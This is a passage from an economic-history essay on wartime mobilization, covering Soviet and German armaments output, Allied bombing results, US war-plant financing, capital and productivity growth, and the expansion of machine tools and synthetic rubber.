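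The losses also threatened weapons production, because arms factories need steel, power and workers fit enough to work. Harrison judges that the war effort of 1942 could not have continued in that form for more than a few months. A government can therefore exceed its mobilization ceiling for a while by depriving the industries and people that its arms factories depend on, but its output will be lower later. This matters when extrapolating from the Soviet surge, since the year of fastest growth was also the least sustainable.

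Harrison credits the stabilization of the economy to the victories at Stalingrad and Kursk and to foreign aid. Most of the aid came through Lend-Lease, the programme under which the United States supplied its allies without charge. Aid made up about 5 per cent of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942 and about 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944. The army fought mostly with Soviet weapons but came to depend on imported vehicles, fuel, food and communications equipment, including a million miles of telephone cable from the United States.

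Aid did not cause the surge of 1942, because little had arrived by the end of that year, when output was already near its peak. Its effect on the following years is harder to judge. Imported food and metals supported weapons output by freeing Soviet workers and factories for other tasks. Aid worth a tenth of total resources also matters more in a country where people are starving and investment has stopped than in a comfortable one. Harrison adds that aid would have been useless without institutions able to use it. Still, after 1942 the Soviet Union had a rich ally beyond the enemy's reach, and a mobilizing country without one should expect to do worse.

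### Speer's armaments index and its revision

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942. His ministry's index of armaments production more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, as Allied bombing intensified. Tripling in two and a half years means a doubling time of about 19 months, which is slow compared with the American and Soviet surges. But early estimates suggested that the armaments workforce had grown by only 30 per cent, and many historians credited Speer with a "production miracle". He had cut the number of weapon types, reduced design changes and made firms share their methods.

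The index makes the rise in new German weapons look larger and more sudden than it was, for reasons given in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005). Speer's officials deliberately chose January and February 1942, when output was low, as the base, which also left out the strong growth between 1938 and 1940. The index included weapons from occupied countries, where output was growing fast, and older equipment that factories had repaired.

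Budraß and his colleagues then examined the annual audits of seven aircraft firms that together represented about half of the German aircraft producers. Their output per worker grew by 17.3 per cent a year in 1938 and 1939, by 9.2 per cent in 1940 and 6 per cent in 1941, but by less than 4 per cent a year in 1942 and 1943. The largest gains therefore came before Speer took office. Budraß and his colleagues trace them to decisions of 1937 and 1938, when the aviation ministry began to pay fixed prices instead of reimbursing costs and concentrated the industry on a few types. The Ju 88 bomber, the chief product, took an average of 100,000 working hours to build in October 1939 and about 15,000 in August 1941.

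The audits suggest that output rose after 1941 mainly because firms had more machines and workers and used them harder. Much of the labour was forced. By 1944, 3.5 million foreign labourers and prisoners of war made up a third of the munitions workforce. At the Heinkel aircraft plant in Oranienburg, concentration camp prisoners were 11 per cent of the manual workers in September 1942 and 53 per cent in March 1944.

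One weakness in this argument is that the aircraft industry came directly under Speer only in March 1944, so the audits are little help in judging what his reforms did for tanks or ammunition. However, aircraft made up about 40 per cent of armaments production, and the aircraft index followed much the same path as the total. *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010), the published version of the study, makes the claim only for "at least" the aircraft industry. Harrison reaches a similar view of armaments as a whole, finding that Speer's reforms put output back on the rising trend of 1939 and 1940 after a stagnant 1941. He quotes the historian Adam Tooze, who concluded that if there was a true armaments miracle in 1942, it happened in the factories of the Urals.

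Germany had spare plant when the bombing began, but the reason is also in dispute. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose investigators examined German plants and records, found that much of industry ran a single shift throughout the war. It attributed this to leaders who expected short wars and saw no need for full mobilization. Harrison, drawing on Richard Overy's work, rejects that explanation. In his account, the government cut civilian consumption and shifted resources heavily into armaments from 1939, but output per munitions worker fell by a quarter in two years. Budraß and his colleagues attribute the single shifts to a labour shortage.

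### Which bombing attacks cut production

British raids on German cities had little effect on war production before the autumn of 1944. The Survey studied ten cities in detail and found that output dropped moderately after a raid and recovered within a few weeks. Most plants stood on the edges of cities, where relatively few bombs fell. The raids killed huge numbers of civilians. In Hamburg in July and August 1943, they destroyed about a third of the houses and, by German estimates, killed 60,000 to 100,000 people.

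American bombers attacked particular industries by day, though only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precise targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The table gives the Survey's findings for four targets.

| Target | Start of main attacks | Fall in output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt | August 1943 | to 35 per cent of the earlier level in September | earlier level by autumn 1944 |
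| Me 109 fighter plants | summer 1943 | from 725 a month in July to 357 in December | total aircraft output higher in March 1944 than in January |
| Synthetic rubber plant at Hüls | June 1943 | closed for a month | 72 per cent of capacity after three months, full output after seven |
| Synthetic oil plants | May 1944 | from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September | slight, in November and December |

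The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on Schweinfurt measurably affected essential war production, although the city made about half of Germany's ball bearings and almost every weapon needs them. Manufacturers had large stocks of bearings and redesigned equipment to use other kinds. The bombs wrecked buildings far more than the machine tools inside. After losing 62 of 228 bombers in the second big raid, on 14 October 1943, the attackers did not return for four months, which gave the Germans time to recover.

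The aircraft industry recovered even faster. In the last week of February 1944, bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants, but in March the German air force accepted more planes than in January. A new staff under Speer's ministry split production into small, scattered units and brought unused capacity into service. In 1944 the air force accepted 39,807 aircraft of all types, compared with 15,596 in 1942.

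Rising output does not prove that bombing had no effect, because production might have risen further without it, and part of the fall in late 1943 came from the decision to disperse the plants. The extra aircraft did not restore Germany's air power, because American escort fighters destroyed planes and experienced pilots faster than Germany could replace them. By the spring of 1944 German fighter opposition was no longer effective. The Survey could not establish what happened to the thousands of fighters accepted later that year, but it suggested that some existed only in the production figures, which is plausible given how the index counted repairs.

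Oil was different because Germany got almost all its aviation fuel from 13 synthetic plants, large chemical complexes that were hard to divide or hide. Geilenberg, the official in charge of restoring them, had as many as 350,000 workers, who made repairs quickly. The largest plant, at Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first attack on 12 May 1944. It restarted two days after an attack on 7 July and three days after another on 20 July. But the bombers kept returning before the repairs were complete. In 22 attacks they dropped 18,328 tons on Leuna, about 50 per cent more than they dropped on the whole ball-bearing industry. From the first attack to the end of the war, the plant averaged 9 per cent of its capacity.

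A plant's average output under attack thus depends on the time between attacks relative to the time needed for repair. Leuna recovered much faster than Schweinfurt but still produced almost nothing. Germany could draw on stocks of bearings while it rebuilt the bearing plants, but its oil reserves lasted only about six months. The same chemical plants also supplied most of its nitrogen, which farms and explosives factories needed. Nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons a month to 20,000 by the end of 1944, and manufacturers began to pad shells with rock salt. In early 1945 the Russians overran 1,200 German tanks that had run out of fuel at the Vistula.

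The attackers could do this only after they had beaten the German fighters and built up a very large force. They dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, compared with 150,700 tons in all of 1943. This bombing stopped the steel industry and badly disrupted the electricity supply. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe*, the Survey also judged the effect on transport catastrophic. By then Germany was losing territory, fuel and materials all at once, and the Survey concluded that it could not determine how much of the collapse in production came from the raids on cities.

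## How much of the wartime surge was new productive capital

Soviet weapons output surged in 1942 while the country's stock of plant and machines shrank. The American record is harder to interpret, because the United States converted existing industry and built new factories at the same time. Between 1941 and 1944 its munitions output grew 7.2-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Its manufacturing capital grew by roughly 40 to 55 per cent over the same period, which implies a doubling time of about five or six years. Other factors must have contributed, such as the hiring of idle workers, longer hours, better methods, and plants and materials taken from civilian industry.

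### Idle workers, longer hours and extra shifts

The Depression had left a reserve of unused labour and plant. Unemployment was still close to 15 per cent in 1940 (Field 2018, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*). But most of the reserve was back at work before war production took off. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, finds that the economy was close to full employment by the time the United States entered the war in December 1941. By then the government had done barely 5 per cent of its real defence spending for 1940 to 1945, and factories had completed one in twelve of the period's aircraft (Field 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*). Civilian recovery had taken up much of the slack, with car production in early 1941 approaching its 1929 level. Some slack remained, since unemployment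 in 1941 was still well above its wartime low.

The economic historian Robert Higgs measured the reserve differently in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), by adding up the share of the labour force that was either unemployed or engaged in the war. A text of his published by the Independent Institute, a free-market research organisation, puts this share at 17.6 per cent in fiscal year 1940, almost all of it unemployment, and at more than 40 per cent in fiscal years 1943 to 1945, almost all of it war-related employment. So even if every idle worker of 1940 had joined the war effort, they would have supplied less than half of the people it used. The others left civilian work or entered the labour force for the first time.

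Longer running hours also helped, mainly at the beginning. Ilzetzki used aircraft plants' monthly shift reports to calculate how intensively they used their capital. He defined full use as running 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with as many workers as on the Monday morning shift. Plants normally ran at about 35 per cent of that, or 60 hours a week. The median aircraft plant reached 52 per cent at the end of 1942, which by itself would raise output by half. Utilization then fell for the rest of the war, while output kept rising. The average working week in the median plant also fell, from nearly 50 hours in 1942 to about 45.

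American aircraft plants therefore never came close to running round the clock. In principle they could have made more aircraft with the same buildings and machines, but they would have needed more workers, who were already scarce.

### The Defense Plant Corporation

When rearmament began in 1940, officials and bankers expected private companies to pay for new war plants. The companies were reluctant because the government had abruptly cancelled its contracts after the First World War, and because nobody knew how long the new orders would last. Bossie and Mason (2020), in *The Public Role in Economic Transformation*, describe how the government tried one incentive after another until it built and owned the plants itself.

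The first incentive was a tax break that let a company write off an approved war plant at 20 per cent a year instead of the usual 5 per cent for buildings and 10 per cent for equipment. It covered $6.5 billion of investment, but mostly in safe projects with an obvious peacetime use, which companies would probably have built anyway. Under a second scheme, the company borrowed to build the plant and the government reimbursed it in 60 monthly instalments. Payment began only when the plant was finished, so the company and its bank carried the risk until then, and few were interested.

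In August 1940 the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation as a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), its main lending agency during the Depression. The Defense Plant Corporation paid for plants, kept ownership and leased them to private operators. Wright Aeronautical, for example, needed more capacity to fill a contract for 12,000 aircraft engines. If Wright borrowed the money, it would be in serious trouble if the orders stopped, and if they continued it would own a factory that the government had in effect paid for. The Corporation solved both problems by owning the plant and leasing it to Wright for one dollar a year.

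Bossie and Mason put new federal investment in war industries at about $20 billion, more than two-thirds of all such investment. An essay by Higgs for the Foundation for Economic Education gives $17.2 billion of gross government industrial investment, about nine-tenths of it in manufacturing. According to Bossie and Mason, the Defense Plant Corporation authorised $9.7 billion and disbursed $7.8 billion. PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?* gives disbursements of more than $9 billion, which is closer to the amount authorised. Between 1941 and 1944 the United States made about $158 billion worth of munitions. Even on the highest estimate, the government put about one dollar into new industrial plant for every eight dollars of munitions.

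The Corporation authorised 65 per cent of its funds for machinery and equipment and 33 per cent for construction, according to *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (Henderson, 1946). Henderson, who chaired the RFC, lists aircraft, engines and parts as the largest item, at $3.2 billion, followed by aluminium and magnesium at $1.3 billion. By the end of the war the Corporation owned between 10 and 12 per cent of American industrial capacity, according to the journal American Affairs, and its investments accounted for 71 per cent of the production of aircraft and aircraft engines.

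The government paid for nearly all the plants that made products the country had hardly made before, while established companies did much of the investing in their own fields. Henderson credits the RFC with three-quarters of the wartime expansion in steel, aircraft and machine-tool plants, but Bossie and Mason say that steel companies carried out the large majority of investment in their industry. Both may be right, because the RFC lent money for projects that companies built and owned.

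### How fast manufacturing capital grew

The usual statistics of private capital left out plants that the government owned and companies operated. Robert J. Gordon pointed this out in a 1969 paper, *$45 Billion of U.S. Private Investment Has Been Mislaid*. Field used Gordon's estimates to calculate how much government plant would add to the private manufacturing stock in each year, both in 1958 prices.

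The next table lists these percentages alongside RFC commitments and munitions output. Its growth figures for manufacturing capital assume that the private stock stayed constant. In 1942, for example, total capital grew by a factor of 1.27 / 1.08 = 1.18, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / ln 1.18, or a little over four years.

| Year | RFC commitments to war plant ($ billion) | Government plant as % of private manufacturing capital | Growth of manufacturing capital | Doubling time of capital (years) | Munitions ($ billion) | Doubling time of munitions output (years) |
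|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1.8 | 8 | | | 8.5 | |
| 1942 | 5.1 | 27 | 18% | 4.3 | 31.6 | 0.5 |
| 1943 | 1.5 | 41 | 11% | 6.6 | 56.4 | 1.2 |
| 1944 | 0.6 | 50 | 6% | 11 | 61.3 | 8.3 |

Government plant raised manufacturing capital by 39 per cent between 1941 and 1944, an average doubling time of 6.3 years. This assumes that private capital stood still, which may be slightly wrong. Field (2018) finds that private capital grew by 3.9 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, though probably more slowly during the war, when the government restricted civilian investment. If it grew at that rate during the war too, total manufacturing capital rose by 56 per cent over the three years, a doubling time of 4.7 years.

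Other estimates give slower growth. *The Macroeconomics of War and Peace* (Braun and McGrattan, 1993) cites Gordon's finding that the manufacturing stock, including government plant, grew by 30 per cent between 1940 and 1945, which implies a doubling time of about 13 years. Field's calculation for 1941 to 1948 gives growth of 6.75 per cent a year, or a doubling time of about 10 years, but by 1948 government plant had fallen to 32 per cent of the private stock. Gordon later widened the estimate to all non-farm business apart from housing. According to an article by Higgs from the Independent Institute, Gordon found that capital input rose by 28 per cent between 1930 and 1944, whereas earlier figures showed a fall of 7.4 per cent. Gordon thought this helped to explain how the country could produce so much. Even so, capital would take about 39 years to double at that rate.

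None of these figures exactly measures how much useful work the machines could do. Field thinks his estimates understate the growth of capital services, because the stock was becoming younger and contained more short-lived equipment. Higgs argues the opposite for private capital, because plants that ran two or three shifts wore out faster than standard depreciation formulas allow. Neither correction is likely to shorten a doubling time of several years to about one year.

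Capital grew much faster in the industries that received most of the new plant. Aluminium capacity rose from 325 million pounds a year in 1939 to 2.3 billion in 1943, doubling about every 17 months. In the aircraft industry, the floor space in use grew by a factor of about 2.5 after January 1942, according to Ilzetzki. If that growth took two years, floor space doubled about every 18 months. Some of the added space was probably in converted buildings, so this figure may overstate new construction. These industries could expand quickly because the rest of the economy supplied their steel, machines and builders, which it could not do if every industry had to expand at once.

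### How much of the surge to credit to new plant

The government's share of national output shows how much the country redirected. Federal spending rose from 8–10 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the 1930s to an average of about 40 per cent from 1942 to 1945, according to Bossie and Mason. On average, 23 per cent of GDP went to contracts for goods and services and 7 to 8 per cent to government payrolls, including soldiers. According to Ilzetzki, consumption and investment by all levels of government rose from 9 per cent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 per cent in 1945 and fell to 16 per cent by 1948.

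As a rough calculation, munitions output is W = s × u × a × K, where s is the war's share of output, u is utilization, a is output per unit of capital and K is the capital stock. Between 1941 and 1944, s rose from 9 to 40 per cent, a factor of about 4.4, and K rose by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing the 7.2-fold increase in munitions by both leaves a factor of about 1.2 for u and a together. On a logarithmic scale, the shift towards war production accounts for about 75 per cent of the increase, new capital for 17 per cent, and utilization and output per unit of capital for 8 per cent. If private capital also grew by 3.9 per cent a year, new capital accounts for 23 per cent, and utilization and output per unit of capital for only 2 per cent.

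These percentages are approximate, partly because the output share covers the whole economy while the capital figure covers only manufacturing. A more serious problem is that most government plants were built for war production, so they raised s as well as K. If a country builds aircraft factories and leaves its car factories alone, its weapons share rises without any conversion.

New plant looks much more important when government plant is compared with munitions output alone. In 1944 government plant made up a third of all manufacturing capital, and munitions were about 40 per cent of manufacturing output. If a dollar of government plant produced as much as a dollar of private plant, the government's third could have produced more than four-fifths of the munitions. The real share was lower, because many of these plants made aluminium, steel or fuel for private factories to use.

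The website Albion Alumni, citing a study by McGrane, reports that there are no data on how far prewar plants switched to war work, but it gives an estimate for 1942. The Federal Reserve's index rose by only 26 points for industry as a whole and, on the most natural reading of the passage, by 56 points for war production. At least half of the increase in war output therefore seems to have come from converted plants. The index is an imperfect guide because, according to Field, by 1944 more than half of it was based on hours worked multiplied by officials' optimistic guesses about productivity.

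The two calculations answer different questions. Without the new plants, the United States would have made far fewer aircraft, because no civilian industry had enough aluminium capacity to convert. But the plants added little to the country's total capital, and they greatly increased weapons output only because the existing economy could supply them with workers, power and materials.

### The car industry and Willow Run

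Car making was the largest civilian industry that the government converted. In 1939 car makers used 18 per cent of the country's steel, 80 per cent of its rubber, 34 per cent of its lead and between 10 and 14 per cent of its copper, tin and aluminium. Government economists did not expect the country to be able to make both millions of cars and a large number of tanks and aircraft. Industry leaders resisted cuts in car production, claiming that only a small part of their plant and equipment was suitable for military work. They also feared that factories would stand idle between the end of car production and the first large military orders, and some officials in Washington agreed.

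A modest reduction in car production began in August 1941. From 1 January 1942 the government banned the sale of new cars and trucks, and on 22 February all production of passenger cars, commercial trucks and car parts stopped. Dealers still held 520,000 cars, which they could sell only to buyers with a permit. Design work on new models stopped for 30 months, and the industry did not make cars again until October 1945.

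Field thinks the industry underestimated how much it could convert. Buildings, workers, managers and mass-production methods could all shift to war work. In Field's view, the wartime achievement was mostly that companies applied techniques they had learned making cars and refrigerators to aircraft and other weapons, most of them designed before the war. Trucks needed the least adjustment, and factories made close to 2.4 million of them for the military between 1942 and 1945.

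The specialised tools were much less useful. Mass production relied on machines, dies and frames made for a single product, and a die that shapes a car door cannot shape part of an aircraft. In early 1942 companies sent many of these tools, along with half-finished assemblies, to be melted down. War production therefore needed new tooling even in old buildings, which helps explain why the Defense Plant Corporation spent most of its money on machinery. Factories also needed new tools when they switched from one weapon to another, such as a new bomber.

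Ford tried to apply the methods of the car industry to aircraft at its Willow Run plant near Detroit, which made the B-24, a heavy bomber designed by the aircraft company Consolidated. Field calls the plant "huge and problem-plagued". One difficulty was that the armed forces kept asking for changes as they learned from combat. An assembly line with single-purpose tools saves labour only if the product stays the same, so Ford resisted the changes and eventually refused to make any more.

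Crews flew thousands of new aircraft from the factories to 19 modification centres, where workers replaced equipment that had just been installed. Field concludes that the production figures therefore somewhat overstate the rate of finished output. Ilzetzki describes the arrangement more favourably, as an agreement between the Army Air Forces and the War Production Board to buy standard models so that factories could mass-produce them. Both descriptions are plausible, because the centres added work not counted in the factory figures, but stopping the line for every change would probably have cost more.

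Plants took a long time to go from financing to full production. The RFC's commitments peaked at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 1942, more than a quarter of its 1940–1945 total. Aircraft deliveries peaked two years later, in March 1944. Ilzetzki finds that spending on structures and equipment became usable floor space about nine months later, so much of the remaining time probably went into installing tools, hiring and learning.

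Early orders mattered for the same reason. Another chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes the success of the aircraft programme largely to the expansion of plant in 1940 and 1941. The United States had time for this expansion because it was not yet at war. The industry built aircraft largely by hand until 1940 and was using mass production by 1942.

### Did the war make industry more productive?

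The dispute over productivity matters for what would happen if the surge were repeated. If American industry permanently learned during the war to get more from each worker and machine, mobilization itself might raise the rate at which an economy can grow. Gordon defends this view in his 2016 history of American growth, arguing that shipyards and aircraft plants learned quickly under pressure, that the same happened throughout manufacturing, and that the gains lasted because "people do not forget". He estimates that total factor productivity (output relative to a weighted combination of labour and capital) grew by about 3.4 per cent a year in the 1940s, compared with 1.8 per cent in the 1930s.

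Field reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculates productivity growth in manufacturing as

growth of output − 0.7 × growth of labour − 0.3 × growth of capital

Productivity growth here is output growth minus the growth of labour and capital, weighted by their shares in income. Between 1941 and 1948 output grew by 1.98 per cent a year, labour by 1.94 per cent and private capital by 3.90 per cent, so productivity fell by about 0.55 per cent a year. When Field added the government's plants, capital growth rose to 6.75 per cent and the estimated fall in productivity rose to 1.4 per cent a year. Counting this "mislaid" capital strengthens his case that productivity fell, because industry had more machines without correspondingly more output. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates a fall of 3.7 per cent a year for 1941 to 1944.

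Part of the disagreement is about the starting year. Productivity is usually low in a slump because companies keep underused plant and staff. Gordon compares 1940 with 1950, but Field objects that 1940 was a slump year, so the recovery to full employment looks like technical progress. Field measures instead from 1941 to 1948, two years with much lower unemployment, and calculates that productivity in the whole economy could not have grown by more than 2.63 per cent a year. His objection is convincing for the 1940s average, but it does not settle what happened in manufacturing during the war.

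Prices are a harder problem because the government was the only buyer of bombers, so there was no market price to measure how much better one model was than another. Field gives the example of the B-24 and its larger successor, the B-29, which cost about three times as much. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, the higher price reflected quality, and a factory that switched models lost no productivity. If it was worth only two, part of the price increase was inflation, and output grew less than spending did. Wartime officials assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field instead adjusts manufacturing output with consumer prices, which is also questionable for munitions. He accepts that his yearly figures for the war are less certain than his comparison of 1941 with 1948.

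Braun and McGrattan find that productivity across the whole economy grew by 4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944 if government plant is left out of the capital stock. Including the plant reduces the rate to 2.7 per cent, and also allowing for longer running hours reduces it to 2 per cent, which they regard as about average. Their result differs from Field's but does not necessarily contradict it. His own figures for 1941 to 1948 show productivity rising in railways, shops, wholesale trade and utilities, which had to manage with little new capital during the war.

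There is also strong evidence that individual plants improved, which Field does not deny. He argues that the average can fall even when every factory is getting better at making its current product, because factories had to keep starting new products at high cost during the war. Most of what they learned later lost its use. Aircraft, ships and other transport equipment apart from cars made up 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 per cent in 1944 and 2.7 per cent in 1948.

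The productivity decline Field estimates would have reduced output by about 10 per cent over three years, and the fastest productivity growth in Braun and McGrattan would have increased it by about 13 per cent. Munitions output grew more than sevenfold, so economy-wide productivity change explains little of the surge on either estimate, although productivity gains were important in particular plants.

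Higgs objects more broadly to the idea of wartime prosperity. He argues that the national accounts for 1942 to 1946 are partly inaccurate and partly meaningless, because the government ran a command economy in which prices did not reflect what people wanted. He describes the wartime economy as a huge arsenal in which consumers became worse off. The small measured fall in civilian spending does hide some large declines, such as the drop in new homes started from 533,200 in 1941 to 114,600 in 1944. Field agrees that output is a poor guide to welfare in wartime but thinks one can still ask whether factories became more efficient.

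Higgs's argument affects what qualifies as capital growth, but not the number of aircraft and ships. According to his FEE essay, the government's net investment in durable military equipment was $85 billion between 1941 and 1945. At least 90 per cent of it went into combat aircraft, warships, tanks and similar goods, which produce nothing. Roads, bridges, waterworks and other public infrastructure that supports private production grew by 0.15 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, compared with 4.17 per cent between 1929 and 1941.

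Many of the factories also had little use once the war ended. They were in the wrong places or were not built to last, and companies scrapped most of the single-purpose tools. The government sold many plants for a fraction of their cost, often because only one buyer came forward. Others proved valuable, including the new aluminium plants and the pipelines from Texas to the East Coast. Jaworski's *World War II and the Industrialization of the American South* compares Southern counties to test whether wartime investment started lasting growth. Counties that received more of it did not grow faster after the war, although the paper does not rule out benefits to particular companies or industries.

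## Machine tools and synthetic rubber: wartime cases of new capacity

New plant contributed less to the American surge than conversion did, but a few industries grew almost entirely by adding it. Of these, machine tools and synthetic rubber are the most useful for judging how fast machine industry can expand. Machine tools make the parts of other machines, including other machine tools, so their number is a fairly direct measure of a country's productive capital in metalworking. The synthetic rubber industry barely existed in the United States in 1941, and car factories could not be converted to make rubber.

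### Machines that make machines

A machine tool is a power-driven machine, too heavy to carry, that shapes metal. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business, in *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), counted more than 300 types. Lathes, drilling machines and planers cut metal away in chips, while presses and drop hammers shear, hammer or squeeze it into shape. Weapons contain many parts made this way. According to *Production Goes to War*, a War Production Board booklet, a bomber had more than 30,000 different parts, and its engines alone contained 8,000 pieces of metal that needed machining.

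The machine tool industry was tiny. In 1940 Time described about 800 small family firms that hardly used mass production. Most American industrial production depended on the $100–150 million of tools they sold in a normal year. Sales swung sharply because manufacturers buy tools mainly when they are expanding. The *Machine Tool Shipments Index, Value for United States*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, fell from 285 in 1929 to 38 in 1932.

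Foreign orders started the wartime expansion before the US government did. After the fall of France, Britain became the main customer of the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company. It bought $16.5 million of machines in 1940, when the company's total sales rose from $13.7 million to $31.5 million, according to American Machinist's *Machining for freedom*. The next table shows the whole industry's output, using trade association figures from *Tooling up for 44-54?*, a 1942 Time article. The 1942 figure is a forecast.

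| Year | Machine tool output ($ million) | Multiplier | Doubling time of output (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prewar year | about 150 | | |
| 1940 | 450 | | |
| 1941 | 775 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 1942 | 1,500 | 1.9 | 13 |

The forecast was probably close. In December 1942 the War Production Board announced that more than $1 billion of machine tool orders were unfilled and would take nine months to fill, which implies output of at least $1.3 billion a year. According to the same announcement (*Machine Tools*, Wairarapa Times-Age, 1942), production was 15 times the 1939 level. The Senate committee later reported that production had risen more than tenfold over the prewar average within three years. Tenfold to fifteenfold growth in three years means a doubling time of 9 to 11 months, similar to that of military aircraft over the same period.

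Orders still exceeded output, so the government decided who got tools first, using a priorities system that American Machinist, the industry's trade magazine, credits to its former publisher Mason Britton. The Defense Plant Corporation also placed pool orders, promising to buy tools before any weapons maker had ordered them so that builders could start early. Skilled workers were harder to find. An article by Rosenblatt quotes Donald Nelson, the Board's first chairman, on the shortage of craftsmen and on President Roosevelt's call in April 1941 for tools to run round the clock.

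### How fast the stock of machine tools grew

Output of machine tools can grow tenfold while the number in use grows much more slowly, because factories already have the tools of earlier decades. American Machinist reports that the industry built more machine tools from 1940 to 1943 than it had between 1900 and 1940. Few tools built before 1900 can still have been working in 1940, so the new tools probably outnumbered the existing stock. If the country had exported none of the new tools and factories had scrapped none of the old ones, the stock would have more than doubled in four years.

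The sales figures allow a rough check on how fast the stock of machine tools grew. If normal output of $150 million a year only replaced tools that wore out after 20 years, the prewar stock was worth $3 billion (20 × $150 million). From 1940 to 1942 the industry made about $2.7 billion of tools, of which $0.45 billion would have replaced worn-out ones. The remaining $2.3 billion would have raised the stock by about three-quarters, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 years. If tools lasted 30 years, the prewar stock was larger and the doubling time was 5.1 years. Even at the pace of 1942, the best year, the stock would have taken 2.3 to 3.1 years to double.

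These estimated doubling times are probably too short, because they ignore wartime price increases and exports, which were large. Britain took more than half of Cincinnati's sales in 1940, and thousands of American tools went to the Soviet Union, according to a history published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies. A doubling time of around five years for the tools in American factories seems more likely than three or four, and is only a little shorter than the five or six years for manufacturing capital as a whole.

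A larger stock of machine tools also raises output in proportion only if it has the right mix, since extra lathes do not help a plant short of grinders. Ristuccia and Tooze (2016), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, compiled data on the number and type of tools in American and German metalworking between 1929 and 1944. They found that the two countries used similar types of machines in different proportions, which goes against the usual contrast between American mass production and flexible European workshops.

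### Why tool output fell before the war ended

Machine tool output peaked in 1942, according to American Machinist, two years before aircraft output, because a factory buys its tools when it expands and can then use them for years. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 lathes and replaces 50 of them a year. If it expands by 10 per cent, it needs another 100 that year, so its orders triple to 150. If it then stops expanding, its orders fall back to 50, although it is making more than ever.

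Spending on new facilities followed this pattern across the economy. The War Production Board put the value of construction and equipment installed at $21.8 billion in 1942, $15 billion in 1943 and $9.3 billion in 1944. In July 1944 it began letting manufacturers order machine tools for civilian production without a priority rating. The fall in tool output therefore reflects the end of a planned expansion and does not show that the tool builders had reached a physical limit. An industry built to reproduce itself would go on needing tools as long as it grew.

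In early 1942, Time magazine estimated that most weapons then in use had been made six months earlier, in plants that opened in 1941 with tools ordered in late 1940. It expected tools built in 1942 to produce weapons that would see action only in late 1943 or 1944. A country that orders tools after a war begins must therefore fight for more than a year with the capacity it already has.

The United States could not easily repeat the achievement. After the Second World War the industry fell into what the Senate committee called a "violent depression", while the government sold off surplus tools cheaply. A private university in Iowa reportedly paid $4,480 for 62 machines that had cost the government $204,417, then resold 45 of them for more than $120,000. When the Korean War began in 1950, the committee at first expected the industry to match its wartime growth. Eighteen months later manufacturers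 were still complaining of shortages, and one company in Alabama learned that it could not count on getting a new grinder in less than 15 months. Industry spokesmen blamed the slump and slow decisions in Washington. Critics said the builders were reluctant to expand or subcontract work.

### Building a synthetic rubber industry

The United States used 781,000 long tons of natural rubber in 1941 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), almost all of it from Southeast Asia. By April 1942 Japan had cut off nearly all of that supply. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, puts the loss at 97 per cent and calls rubber the only strategic material with effectively no domestic source. About 70 per cent of the rubber went into tyres, so the shortage threatened the use of trucks and aircraft.

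The ability to make synthetic rubber was already more than two decades old, according to Technical Reports and Standards' *The Synthetic Rubber Program*, a Library of Congress history. The main wartime type, called Buna S or GR-S, combines butadiene and styrene. Manufacturers can make both chemicals from petroleum, and can also make butadiene from grain alcohol.

The government had about 18 months of warning and used little of it. In June 1940 Congress authorised the agency that became the Rubber Reserve Company to buy strategic supplies. By November officials were planning a synthetic rubber programme based on a proposal from Standard Oil of New Jersey. Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal lending agencies, cancelled the programme in February 1941 because he saw no "extraordinary emergency" that justified the expense. His office claimed that the country had enough natural rubber for three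 years. In March he proposed instead that each of the four big rubber companies build a demonstration plant for 2,500 tons a year, but he provided no money for making butadiene.

The full synthetic rubber programme began only after Japan entered the war. The government spent about $700 million on 51 plants, roughly half of it on butadiene plants and a quarter on the plants that combined the ingredients. In 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee recommended adding 140,000 long tons of yearly Buna S capacity and converting some oil refineries to make butadiene. It also advised officials to stop changing the existing plans, since every redesign would delay construction.

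Construction itself was fast. At Institute, West Virginia, site of the largest government plant, builders started two styrene units in July 1942, and the first was working in April 1943. They started three rubber-making units in August 1942, which began operating seven months later. At the peak, nearly 7,000 men worked round the clock in 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

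In the next table, the totals for all synthetic rubber come from the War Production Board, and those for GR-S come from the Polymer Science Learning Center, a chemistry education site.

| Year | All synthetic rubber (long tons) | Multiplier | Doubling time of output (months) | GR-S (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,383 | | | |
| 1942 | 22,434 | 2.7 | 8 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 231,722 | 10.3 | 4 | 182,259 |
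| 1944 | 753,111 | 3.3 | 7 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | | | | 756,042 |

Output grew 90-fold from 1941 to 1944, an average annual multiplier of 4.5 and a doubling time of 5.5 months. Denain and Rivière give a similar multiplier of 4.65. Part of the growth in 1944 comes from a full year's production at plants that had opened during 1943. Output had nearly stopped growing by the middle of 1944, with annual rates of 796,000 tons in the second quarter and 804,000 in the fourth.

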